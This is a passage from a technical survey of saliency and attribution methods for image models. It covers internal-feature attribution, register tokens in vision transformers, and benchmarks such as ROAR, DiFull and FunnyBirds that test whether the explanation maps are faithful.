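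Many diffusion models also amplify the influence of the reference through a procedure called guidance. At each step, they predict the noise once with the reference ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_u$), and then use

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_u+s\,(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u).$$

With $s=5$, the difference that the reference makes is five times as large. The attention weights at that step don't include this factor, although the weights may change at later steps because the image has changed. When Park and Jang switched guidance off in examples from Paint-by-Example, attention spread beyond the area to be filled.

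Even within cross-attention, a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the features it passes on may be close to zero or may barely affect the output of later layers. One could test this directly by replacing the reference patches that received the most attention, generating the image again with the same noise and prompt, and comparing the change with that from replacing patches that received little attention. Park and Jang neither report such a test nor alter the attention weights during generation.

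They come closest in an experiment with their own try-on model. Its maps showed scattered, misaligned attention in one layer, so they added training terms that concentrate the attention and align it with the right parts of the shirt. The refined model reproduced colours more consistently, and its structural similarity to the real photographs rose from 0.840 to 0.864. This suggests the maps helped find a real weakness. But training changed the rest of the model too, so the improvement doesn't show that the highlighted regions of the reference controlled any particular patch of the output.

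## Letting a person choose the feature to be explained

Most saliency maps explain one target that a researcher chose in advance. An interactive tool lets the user choose the target, which can be an output, such as a patch of an enhanced image, or a feature inside the network. The user looks at the regions credited with it, changes the picture or the selection, and looks again. Features inside the network offer many more choices, and they can separate kinds of evidence that a class score combines, such as ears, fur and grass.

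### How the scores change when the target is an internal feature

Suppose a network computes the output of the three-region picture, max(0, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃), by way of two internal features:

$$h_1=r_1+2r_2+r_3,\qquad h_2=2r_3,\qquad f=\max(0,\ h_1-h_2).$$

At brightness (3, 1, 1) the features are 6 and 2, and the output is 4. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives these scores:

| Target | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Total |
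|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature h₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Feature h₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Output, through h₁ only | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Output, through h₂ only | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Output | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |

Region 3 raises both features but lowers the output, because the output subtracts h₂. A user who selects h₁ and sees region 3 highlighted would be wrong to conclude that region 3 supports the class.

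The two partial rows add up to the scores for the whole output, but the split between them depends on how this network calculates the output. A network that calculates it directly from the regions gives the same answer as this one for every picture and has no feature h₁ to select.

### By position, by channel or by group

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents interactive diagrams for GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Each layer's activations consist of one number for every channel at every position, where a channel is one feature detector applied across the image. Users can't tell from a channel's index what it detects, so the diagrams represent each channel with a generated image that strongly activates it. In the diagram for a photograph of a labrador, one of these images looks like a floppy ear.

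The score of an activation $A_{p,c}$, at position $p$ in channel $c$, is the activation times the gradient of the target $y$:

$$s_{p,c}=A_{p,c}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{p,c}}.$$

The target can be a class score or a feature in a later layer. Summing over channels gives one score per position. When a user hovers over a position, the diagram lists the classes it supports most and highlights related positions in other layers. Summing over positions instead gives one score per channel. Hovering over a channel shows where it is active, and clicking it shows the lower channels that contributed most to it and the higher channels it supports most. The hover map can mislead because a channel may be active in places where it has no effect on the class.

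Both sums lose information. Here is an invented layer with two positions and two channels:

| | Left | Right | Sum for the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fence | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Sum for the position | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Combining the scores by position makes the left side seem irrelevant. Combining them by channel shows that the ear supports the class and the fence opposes it, but not where either one matters. Displaying every score would preserve this information, but a real layer has tens of thousands of scores.

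Olah and colleagues' compromise is to find a small number of groups that approximate all the activations:

$$A_{p,c}\approx\sum_g U_{p,g}\,V_{g,c},\qquad U,V\ge 0.$$

Each group $g$ has a map $U$ of where it occurs and a list $V$ of the channels in it. The groups have to be recalculated for each image. They describe what the network detected, which may differ from what affected its decision. Factorising the scores instead of the activations would prioritise what affected the decision.

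Olah and colleagues call their interfaces speculative. Some channels respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single image can misrepresent them. Attribution can also depend on the path from the baseline. They consider attribution sound between adjacent layers, where the mapping is almost linear. In their experience, attribution to high-level features is more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they give no measurements for this. For the position maps, they changed the gradient of max-pooling so that every number in a block gets a share of it, which removes noise and checkerboard patterns. As with guided backpropagation, the maps are easier to read but no longer follow the network's true gradient.

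### Passing gradients only through chosen channels

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) group channels by their effect on the output rather than by their activations. They apply integrated gradients to a hidden layer of ResNet-50, with the highest class score as the target, and sum over positions to get one contribution per channel. They do this for 50,000 photographs, then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs each photograph's contributions from a few recurring patterns. Each pattern, or mode, is a set of channels that tend to drive the output together.

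To find the pixels behind a mode $m$, they follow the gradient from the output to the input, but only through the mode's channels:

$$C_i^{(m)}=x_i\sum_{c\in m}\sum_p\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}}\,\frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i},$$

where $h_{c,p}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$. This is how the two partial rows for the three-region picture came about. Summing $C_i$ over the pixels gives the mode's contribution. If the calculation averages along an integrated-gradients path, the contributions of all the channels in a layer also add up to the change in the class score.

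The maps that users see don't have this property. Melander and colleagues find the modes with integrated gradients but draw the maps with the formula above, which takes less compute. They then discard negative scores, smooth the map and raise its contrast. They also derive the modes from positive contributions only. A feature like h₂, which lowers the output, would therefore be missing from both the modes and the maps.

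The main evidence for the method comes from removing channels. Melander and colleagues removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and had little effect on other classes. A network that kept only the selected channels could recognise only black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels to disable a class when they chose channels by contribution than when they chose them by activation.

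These tests support the choice of channels but not the pixel maps. The evidence for the maps is a few photographs in which two modes linked to "violin" highlight things like shiny wood and hands. Altering the highlighted pixels and measuring whether the mode's contribution falls would test the maps directly.

Removing channels worked less well in the transformer ViT-B. In its later layers, removing the channels chosen by activation reduced accuracy more on unrelated classes than on the target class, so some features that are active for a class may work against it. Removing those chosen by contribution still reduced accuracy mainly on the target class. Melander and colleagues suggest that adding up contributions over all patches, as they do for convolutional networks, may not suit transformers.

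### Activation overlays and interventions

Researchers also train sparse autoencoders to split activations into features that a user can select. They usually explain a feature by showing the photographs in which it is most active, with the active patches coloured. But two features can be active in the same patches and represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is.

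Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, raise or lower the feature and turn the result back into an image. If a patch has activations $h$, the feature has strength $z$ in that patch, and $w$ is the feature's direction, the new activations are

$$h'=h+(\gamma-1)\,z\,w.$$

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A separate network then decodes the patches into a picture. In one example, judging from the photographs, a feature could have represented pale tail feathers, the position of the tail or birds in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggested that it represented colour.

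To measure how much this helps, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features for each of four datasets and two image encoders, with five pairs of similar photographs per feature. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which photograph in each pair activates it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the accuracies for the encoder DINOv3:

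| Evidence | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| High-activation photographs with overlays | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus interventions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| High- and low-activation photographs | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus interventions | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

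When the evidence already included low-activation photographs, adding interventions improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and encoder, all but ImageNet with DINOv3. The gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, while adding the low-activation photographs raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. An interface might therefore help more by including photographs in which the feature is absent than by adding interventions, and doing so takes fewer resources. No condition tested interventions without overlays, so the results show only what interventions add to overlays. The results also don't show what a human user would learn.

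The interventions were often inaccurate. When Gu and colleagues fed the altered pictures back into the encoder, the selected patch feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. A user could therefore see a clear change in the picture and attribute it to a feature that had not increased.

The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, a list of numbers that summarises the whole image. The decoder can't turn this token into a picture, so Gu and colleagues use gradients to find the patch features that influence it and change those instead. Pushing the patches directly along the gradient worked badly. At one strength, it raised the class-token feature by 342.5 inside the network, but the change was −18.5 after decoding and re-encoding. Combining 256 patch features at the same strength raised it by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after decoding and re-encoding.

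Gu and colleagues break down three class-token features in detail, and the same patch feature had the most influence on all three. This patch feature was most active outside the object. They call it an "elsewhere" feature and consider it essential for representing that an object is present. An overlay would show it mostly on the background, although it seems to carry information about the object.

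### Why a late position may not match a place in the picture

The activations at a position in a late layer can depend on any pixel in that position's receptive field. After ten layers of 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each position has a receptive field of 21 by 21 pixels, and horizontally adjacent positions share 20 of their 21 columns. An overlay usually draws the score at the centre of the receptive field, even if the decisive pixels are near its edge. In a vision transformer, attention can carry information from any patch to any other in the first layer.

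Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that some transformers use background patches to store information about the whole image. A transformer represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of the tokens had unusually large values overall (a norm above 150, when most were below 100). These tokens mostly belonged to patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to make predictions from a single token:

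| Prediction | Ordinary patch token | Large-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A token from a patch of empty sky may therefore be enough to identify an aircraft. A map that highlights this patch can correctly show that the network uses the token, but the pixels in the patch didn't supply the information.

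*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of the model OpenCLIP were consistently very active at the large-norm tokens. Jiang and colleagues copied the highest activation of such neurons to patches of their choice and set it to zero everywhere else. The large norms and the attention moved to the chosen patches, even when these formed a heart. Since the photograph had not changed, the bright spots in these attention maps need not mark the evidence. However, setting the neurons to zero everywhere lowered classification accuracy by about 20%, so the network does need the large-norm tokens.

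To fix this, Darcet and colleagues trained transformers with a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't belong to any patch. This removed the large norms from the patches. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%, and a method that uses its features to find objects improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. With OpenCLIP, however, the same method fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. Jiang and colleagues avoid retraining by adding an empty token to an already trained model and moving the large activations into it. A linear model using only this token identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, the same as with the original large-norm tokens. With a token from the centre of the image, it was right 73.3% of the time.

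Large norms do not reliably identify misleading positions. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found bright spots in the attention maps of one DINOv2 model at tokens with ordinary norms. They also found large-norm tokens in small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated such tokens mainly with large models. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), the registers with the largest norms contain the least information about the image.

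Newer models increasingly have built-in registers. DINOv3 has them, and *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses them to exchange information between the images in a sequence and keeps them for later tasks. Registers make patch maps cleaner, but a map of the patches in a late layer leaves out what the registers contributed, much as relevance propagation leaves out the biases. To find the pixels behind that contribution, a user would have to select the register as the target and trace it back to the input.

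### Whether redirecting a classifier improves people's decisions

In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let people choose which regions of an image a classifier used. The classifier, CHM-Corr, identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of training photographs. In the interactive version, users select patches on a 7 by 7 grid, and the classifier makes a new prediction from them. The highlighted patches are therefore known to be the ones the classifier uses.

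Eighteen participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether to accept the classifier's original prediction. Half of the predictions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Original prediction | Accuracy with a fixed explanation | Accuracy with the interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Correct | 85.21% | 86.79% |
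| Incorrect | 60.13% | 59.39% |

Interaction did not significantly improve the participants' decisions. The study was small, and participants' average accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 to 12 percentage points, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. In both versions, participants accepted about 40% of the incorrect predictions.

The gain may have been so small because a changed prediction made participants more suspicious whether or not the original prediction was right. When the prediction stayed the same after they selected new patches, they accepted 91% of the correct predictions and 47% of the incorrect ones. When it changed, they accepted 75% of the correct ones and 35% to 38% of the incorrect ones. The additional errors they caught were therefore partly offset by the correct predictions they rejected. The photographs in these groups may also have differed in difficulty,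 because the participants chose the patches themselves.

Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier research in which interaction improved users' understanding of an AI system and their ability to correct its mistakes. They suggest that interaction didn't help in their own study because the birds were large and centred, so the classifier was usually using the right patches already, and because it often remained wrong whichever patches people selected. Redirecting the classifier might help more in crowded scenes, which the study didn't include.

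## Comparing methods where the responsible region is known

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph looks right even if the network recognised the species from the branch under the bird. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses the term "confirmation bias" for the mistake of accepting such a map. Masking tests measure the network's behaviour instead, but the masked pictures are unlike those in its training data.

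The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that uses training images as baselines. On the lung scans of Brocki and colleagues, it did better in a masking test than integrated gradients with a black baseline, scoring 0.56 against 0.42. But integrated gradients agreed better with the experts' outlines, scoring 0.91 against 0.87. Neither result settles which method is more faithful, because nobody knows which pixels the network used.

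Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing cases where they know in advance which region is responsible, as Hoyer and colleagues did for segmentation by planting textures. For classifiers, researchers have altered the training data, cut connections inside the network, and drawn birds with removable parts. Others keep ordinary photographs and try to fix the masking test.

### Removing pixels and retraining

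Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because altered pictures are unfamiliar to it. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original classifier's accuracy fell mainly because they were unfamiliar.

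Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore trains new networks:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90% of the image.
3. At each level, train five networks from scratch on the altered images and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.

A better map should make accuracy fall faster when the pixels it ranks highest are removed. On three photograph datasets, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from 15 noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Squaring the scores before averaging, or taking their variance instead (VarGrad), did far better than random.

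Retraining removes the unfamiliarity, but it produces a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose every picture of one class has a watermark in each upper corner, and the original network uses only the left one. A correct map ranks the left watermark first. After it is removed, a new network can learn to use the right one, so accuracy doesn't fall and the correct map appears to have failed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues raise this objection in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021). Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and it is part of why they test the removal of different fractions of the pixels, since accuracy should drop once both watermarks are gone. According to *GANMEX* (2020), ROAR indicates whether a method finds the dataset's key features more than how well it explains a particular network.

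Removing pixels also adds information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traced a bird exactly, removing the highlighted pixels would leave a bird-shaped hole, from which the retrained network might recognise the species.

The test also seems to favour smooth maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing the pixels chosen by integrated gradients didn't reduce accuracy on small photographs until 70% were gone, while Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did best. When another method's maps were smoothed, it did as well as those two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. This is probably because neighbouring pixels resemble one another,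 so a network can fill in scattered gaps from the pixels around them but can't fill in a large block.

### Planting a feature that determines the label

Zhou and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a network used a certain part of the image. They took photographs of two similar bird species and assigned new labels by coin toss, so nothing in the original pictures could predict the label. They then altered part of every picture labelled positive by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. A network must use the alteration to label new pictures correctly more than half the time on average.

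Reassigning the labels is essential. In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained networks for which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known. Zhou and colleagues object that when an object and its background both predict the label, a network may use the background alone, in which case a map that gives the object no credit could be correct.

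They also count every place where an alteration could have been. A network can give a negative label because a watermark is missing, and a correct map would then highlight the empty spot. If $F$ is the set of pixels in these places and $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, the measure is

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}.$$

Zhou and colleagues expect a value near 1. A map with equal scores everywhere would get the fraction of the image that $F$ covers.

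They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, of which 70% exceeded 95% accuracy, and compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. None of the methods consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. Its success depended on the type of alteration, and maps often located a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing. Making the alteration more visible led to consistent improvement only for SHAP on watermarks. These results suggest that the methods may miss subtle flaws in a dataset.

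The 69% is less damaging than it sounds, because a perfect ranking can produce it. If every pixel inside a region covering 40% of the image scored 5 and every pixel outside scored 1.5, the measure would be 2/2.9, or 69%. A small amount of noise spread over a large area can lower the measure in the same way.

High accuracy also doesn't prove that the score depends only on the watermark. Suppose the class score is 10 times the watermark's strength plus half the brightness of the sky. The watermark decides every label, but the sky still changes the score, so a faithful map should attribute some of the score to the sky. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee covers what the network needs to be accurate, while most of the methods explain a score for a single picture.

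The same mismatch affects their experiment with labels that still partly depend on the species. If a share $r$ of the labels stays correct, they calculate that a perfect classifier should give the altered region at least $1.5-r$ of the attribution. For example, at $r=0.8$, a network's accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the bird alone, and 1 with the alteration. The Shapley values for accuracy are then at least 0.35 for the alteration and at most 0.15 for the bird, a split of 70% to 30%. Most of the maps didn't follow this bound as $r$ changed. But the bound comes from dividing up accuracy over many pictures, so a map that explains the score for one picture could fall below it without being wrong.

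### Disconnecting cells from the output

A network's wiring can provide a stricter guarantee. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged photographs in grids of two by two and explained the class of one cell. For cell $i$, the measure is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside it:

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{cell }i}\max(0,s_p)}{\sum_{p}\max(0,s_p)}.$$

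A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 1/4. Rao and colleagues tested 11 methods on the classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18, with 2,000 attributions per method in each setting. They used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence.

In the ordinary version, called GridPG, the network processes the entire grid, so credit outside the chosen cell may be correct. If two cells contain similar dogs, features of one dog may raise the score for the other's class. In the disconnected version, DiFull, the convolutional layers process each cell separately, and each cell has its own set of class scores. The other three cells cannot affect the chosen score, so any credit given to them is an error. Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

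GridPG and DiFull rank gradient-based methods and Grad-CAM in opposite orders. Gradient-based maps computed at the input pixels did poorly on GridPG, with nearly as much positive credit outside the cell as inside, but were almost perfect on DiFull. Grad-CAM, applied to the last convolutional layer as usual, did well on GridPG and worse on DiFull.

For example, suppose that gradient times input gives the correct cell positive scores that add up to 110 and negative scores that add up to −100, while in each of the three other cells the sums are 100 and −100. The correct cell then has the highest total, 10 compared with zero for each of the others. But $L$ counts only positive scores, so it is 110/410, or 27%. When the other cells are disconnected, their gradients are exactly zero and $L$ rises to 100%, although the scores inside the correct cell are as noisy as before.

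Grad-CAM shares a fault with Seg-Grad-CAM: it credits a feature wherever the feature is active. In an ordinary grid with one dog, all the credit for a dog feature falls in the dog's cell. In a disconnected grid with dogs in opposite corners, both dogs get the same weight and $L$ drops to 50%, although one of them has no effect on the score. GridPG penalises noise that would cancel out, while DiFull penalises credit in places with no influence, and a method can have either fault without the other.

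The noise explanation suggests blurring the map, so that nearby positive and negative scores cancel before $L$ counts the positive ones. On VGG11, blurred integrated gradients at the input did better on GridPG than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring didn't help gradient times input on ResNet18. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which rescales features during training and mixes up the signs of their contributions. Adding batch normalisation to VGG11 removed the benefit there too.

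Much of Grad-CAM's advantage on GridPG came from explaining only the last part of the network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input located the correct grid cell about as well as Grad-CAM when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same late layer.

RISE did poorly in both versions because pixels in other cells share random masks with the important pixels, and 1,000 masks are too few to average out the resulting error. More masks should reduce it.

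Passing DiFull is only weak evidence that a method's attributions are correct. Guided backpropagation also scored almost perfectly, although it fails the weight-randomisation test and produces nearly the same map for every class. It passes because its backward signal, like a true gradient, can't reach a disconnected cell. The test can detect credit given to disconnected cells, but it can't check whether the scores within the right cell are correct.

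### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses generated pictures of 50 artificial bird species to check the scores of individual parts. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The researchers can redraw the same bird without its beak, with the background filled in correctly, and measure how far the class score falls.

Hesse and colleagues randomly removed between zero and five parts from the birds in half of the training images. When the remaining parts fit several species, they trained the network to treat all of those species as valid answers. Because the training images include incomplete birds, removing parts during testing doesn't produce unfamiliar images, as covering them with black rectangles would. This avoids the problem that ROAR addresses, while still testing the same network that is being explained.

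Their scores cover three properties:

- Completeness combines several checks, such as whether the highlighted parts are enough to preserve the class, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map avoids irrelevant parts.
- Correctness compares the ranking of the parts in the map with the ranking of the measured drops. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, the score is $(1+\rho)/2$, so a random ranking gets 0.5.
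- Contrastivity tests whether maps for two other species highlight the parts that the bird shares with each of them. Guessing again gets 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and method. The overall score is the average of the three properties.

| Method | VGG16, overall | ResNet-50, overall | ViT-B/16, overall | VGG16, correctness | ResNet-50, correctness | ViT-B/16, correctness |
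|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Integrated gradients had the best average across the three networks, although they did poorly with ROAR. An LRP method designed for transformers scored 0.86 on ViT-B/16. BagNet had the highest overall score, 0.90. This network is easier to explain because it classifies small patches separately and adds up the results.

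Correctness was the weakest property for most methods. Most were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. Grad-CAM's correctness score of 0.55 on ResNet-50 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the measured drops, and even RISE's 0.79 on ViT-B/16 corresponds to 0.58.

Some of the overall scores reflect the format of the explanation. LIME scores between 0.86 and 0.91 on completeness but only about 0.30 overall, because Hesse and colleagues used a version that marks pixels only as important or unimportant. That version can't rank the parts, as LIME's coefficients would have, so it scores zero on the other two properties.

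The measured drops are a kind of occlusion score, because Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time. They acknowledge that this assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. That assumption may often fail here. With 9 tails and 6 wings, those two parts alone should identify about 40% of 50 randomly chosen species. If other parts can also identify a species, removing its tail may change the output little, and a map that credits the tail would lose points for describing a real but redundant contribution.

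### Vision transformers and multimodal models

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) is the most independent recent comparison, since it doesn't propose a method of its own. It compares 13 methods on a ResNet-50 and seven newer networks, mostly transformers, using 1,000 photographs. A map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies in a box around the object, which a random pixel does 61% of the time.

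The older rankings were only partly reproduced. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the methods had the same order on every network. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer that uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 98% on ResNet-50 and 93% on ViT-B/16, but 55% on EfficientViT-B2, below the random level. Its variant Grad-CAM++, which weights positions with higher-order derivatives, fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16.

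Scoring against boxes overstates how well the methods locate objects. Grad-CAM had a perfect hit rate on the transformer Swin-B, yet only 51% of its attribution lay within the object's exact outline. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's lead comes largely from using boxes, because VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight networks when they use outlines. But VarGrad already did so on four with boxes. The gap between their average scores also changes little, from a Grad-CAM lead of 0.88 to 0.84 with boxes to a VarGrad lead of 0.50 to 0.49 with outlines. VarGrad, which did well with ROAR, therefore also does fairly well on location, though on Swin-B slight changes to some images altered its maps greatly.

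The box test and FunnyBirds also disagree on ViT-B/16. In the box test, integrated gradients have a hit rate of 64%, barely above random and far below Grad-CAM's 93%, but in FunnyBirds they score 0.82 to Grad-CAM's 0.66. The networks learned different tasks, but the different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values and look at a single pixel, so one noisy score can decide the result. Hesse and colleagues add up signed scores over each part, which lets noise cancel. Their parts are also small, which puts Grad-CAM's coarse grid at a disadvantage.

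Faithfulness correlation, a common measure, did not separate the methods. It hides random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the fall in the score. The averages were all between −0.072 and 0.085. Nishankar and colleagues hid only 20 sets of 224 pixels, each less than 0.5% of the image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the measured correlations had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25. The measure recorded mostly noise in this setup, so the similar averages don't show that the methods are equally faithful.

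*HiLRP* (2026) also found that faithfulness correlation didn't distinguish the methods, which it attributes to modern networks being robust to masking. It reports that each of 14 earlier methods failed on at least one family among 10 architectures. As alternatives to faithfulness correlation, it uses agreement with Shapley values and a check that relevance adds up correctly. That check favours methods built to conserve relevance, and as the αβ-rule showed, infinitely many maps can pass it.

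Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to connect each patch with the class token, did worst in the patch-removal tests of *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026). It scored 0.269 on ImageNet photographs, against 0.340 for LRP. The gap was wider on pictures with two classes of object (0.148 against 0.403), which is to be expected because rollout gives the same map for every class. In FunnyBirds, where each picture has only one bird, rollout's correctness was 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 of the LRP method.

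For multimodal models, the evidence still comes mainly from masking tests. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight methods on questions about images. On correctly answered questions, its own method, VTRACE, had an insertion score of 0.603, ahead of AttnLRP at 0.560 and attention rollout at 0.541. On MAS, another insertion measure, rollout scored higher than AttnLRP for correct answers (0.403 to 0.389) but lower for wrong answers (0.388 to 0.399). VTRACE led throughout these results, but the order of the older methods varied.

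*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) keeps the earlier words of an answer fixed and changes only a few top-ranked regions, so that large masks don't dominate the result. The paper's method did best on all four models tested. These precautions make the altered pictures less unusual, but the researchers still don't know in advance which regions the model used. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method on a model trained to depend on a known feature before relying on the method's maps.

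### What each family of methods requires

The choice of method also depends on access to the model, because gradients and attention weights are unavailable if a service returns only outputs. The run counts below are typical settings for one explanation, and each run of a gradient method includes a backward pass.

| Family | Access needed | Model runs | Question it answers | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
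| Gradient | Gradients | 1 | How does the output respond to a slight change? | Noisy, and zero where the output is flat |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Gradients | About 15 | How large or variable is the gradient near this image? | VarGrad is unstable on some transformers |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20–300 | How does the change from a baseline divide along a path? | Regions that match the baseline score zero |
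| LRP, AttnLRP | Weights and activations | 1 | How does the score divide from layer to layer? | Some rules ignore the class, and new layer types need new rules |
| Grad-CAM | Late activations and gradients | 1 | Where are the late features that support the class? | Coarse, and can credit places with no influence |
| Attention rollout | Attention weights | 1 | Which patches does attention connect to the class token? | Same map for every class |
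| Occlusion | Outputs | About 3,000 for a fine grid | How far does the output fall without this region? | Misses regions that can replace one another |
| RISE, LIME, sampled Shapley values | Outputs | 1,000 or more | What does the region add on average, with others hidden at random? | Random error, and dependence on the fill |
| Mask or greedy selection | Gradients or outputs | About 1,700–9,600 | Which regions are enough? | May return only one of several sufficient sets |

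Running times don't always follow these counts. Nishankar and colleagues measured 11 seconds per image for occlusion, 0.67 for RISE and 0.03 for Grad-CAM. But they recorded a shorter time for SmoothGrad than for the single gradient computation it repeats, so part of the differences must come from the software and how it groups runs.

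## Different inputs that give the same output

In the three-region network, max(0, r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃), the pictures (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) both give an output of 4. With black as the baseline, region 1 gets all the credit in the first picture and region 2 in the second. Someone who knows only that the output was 4 can't tell which region produced it.

The preimage of 4 contains every picture for which r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃ = 4. The integrated gradients for such a picture are (r₁, 2r₂, −r₃), so the output determines their sum but not the individual scores, which depend on the input, the model and the baseline. At (3, 1, 1), the function max(0, r₁ + r₂) also gives 4, but its scores are (3, 1, 0) instead of (3, 2, −1), and using a grey baseline changes them again.

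For larger networks, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define three preimages of an image:

- The layer preimage contains every input that produces the same activations in a chosen layer.
- The logit preimage contains every input with the same raw class scores, or logits.
- The argmax preimage contains every input with the same top class.

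The set of inputs that share an output with a given input either grows or stays the same from one layer to the next, because later layers can't recover a difference that an earlier layer has removed. After the final argmax, this set is the argmax preimage, which contains every input that gets the same predicted class. It includes a masked copy of a photograph if the region left visible is enough to keep the original class.

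### Matching a network's activations from noise

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues sampled inputs that produce the same activations at a given network layer and tested whether people could recognise them. They call these inputs model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

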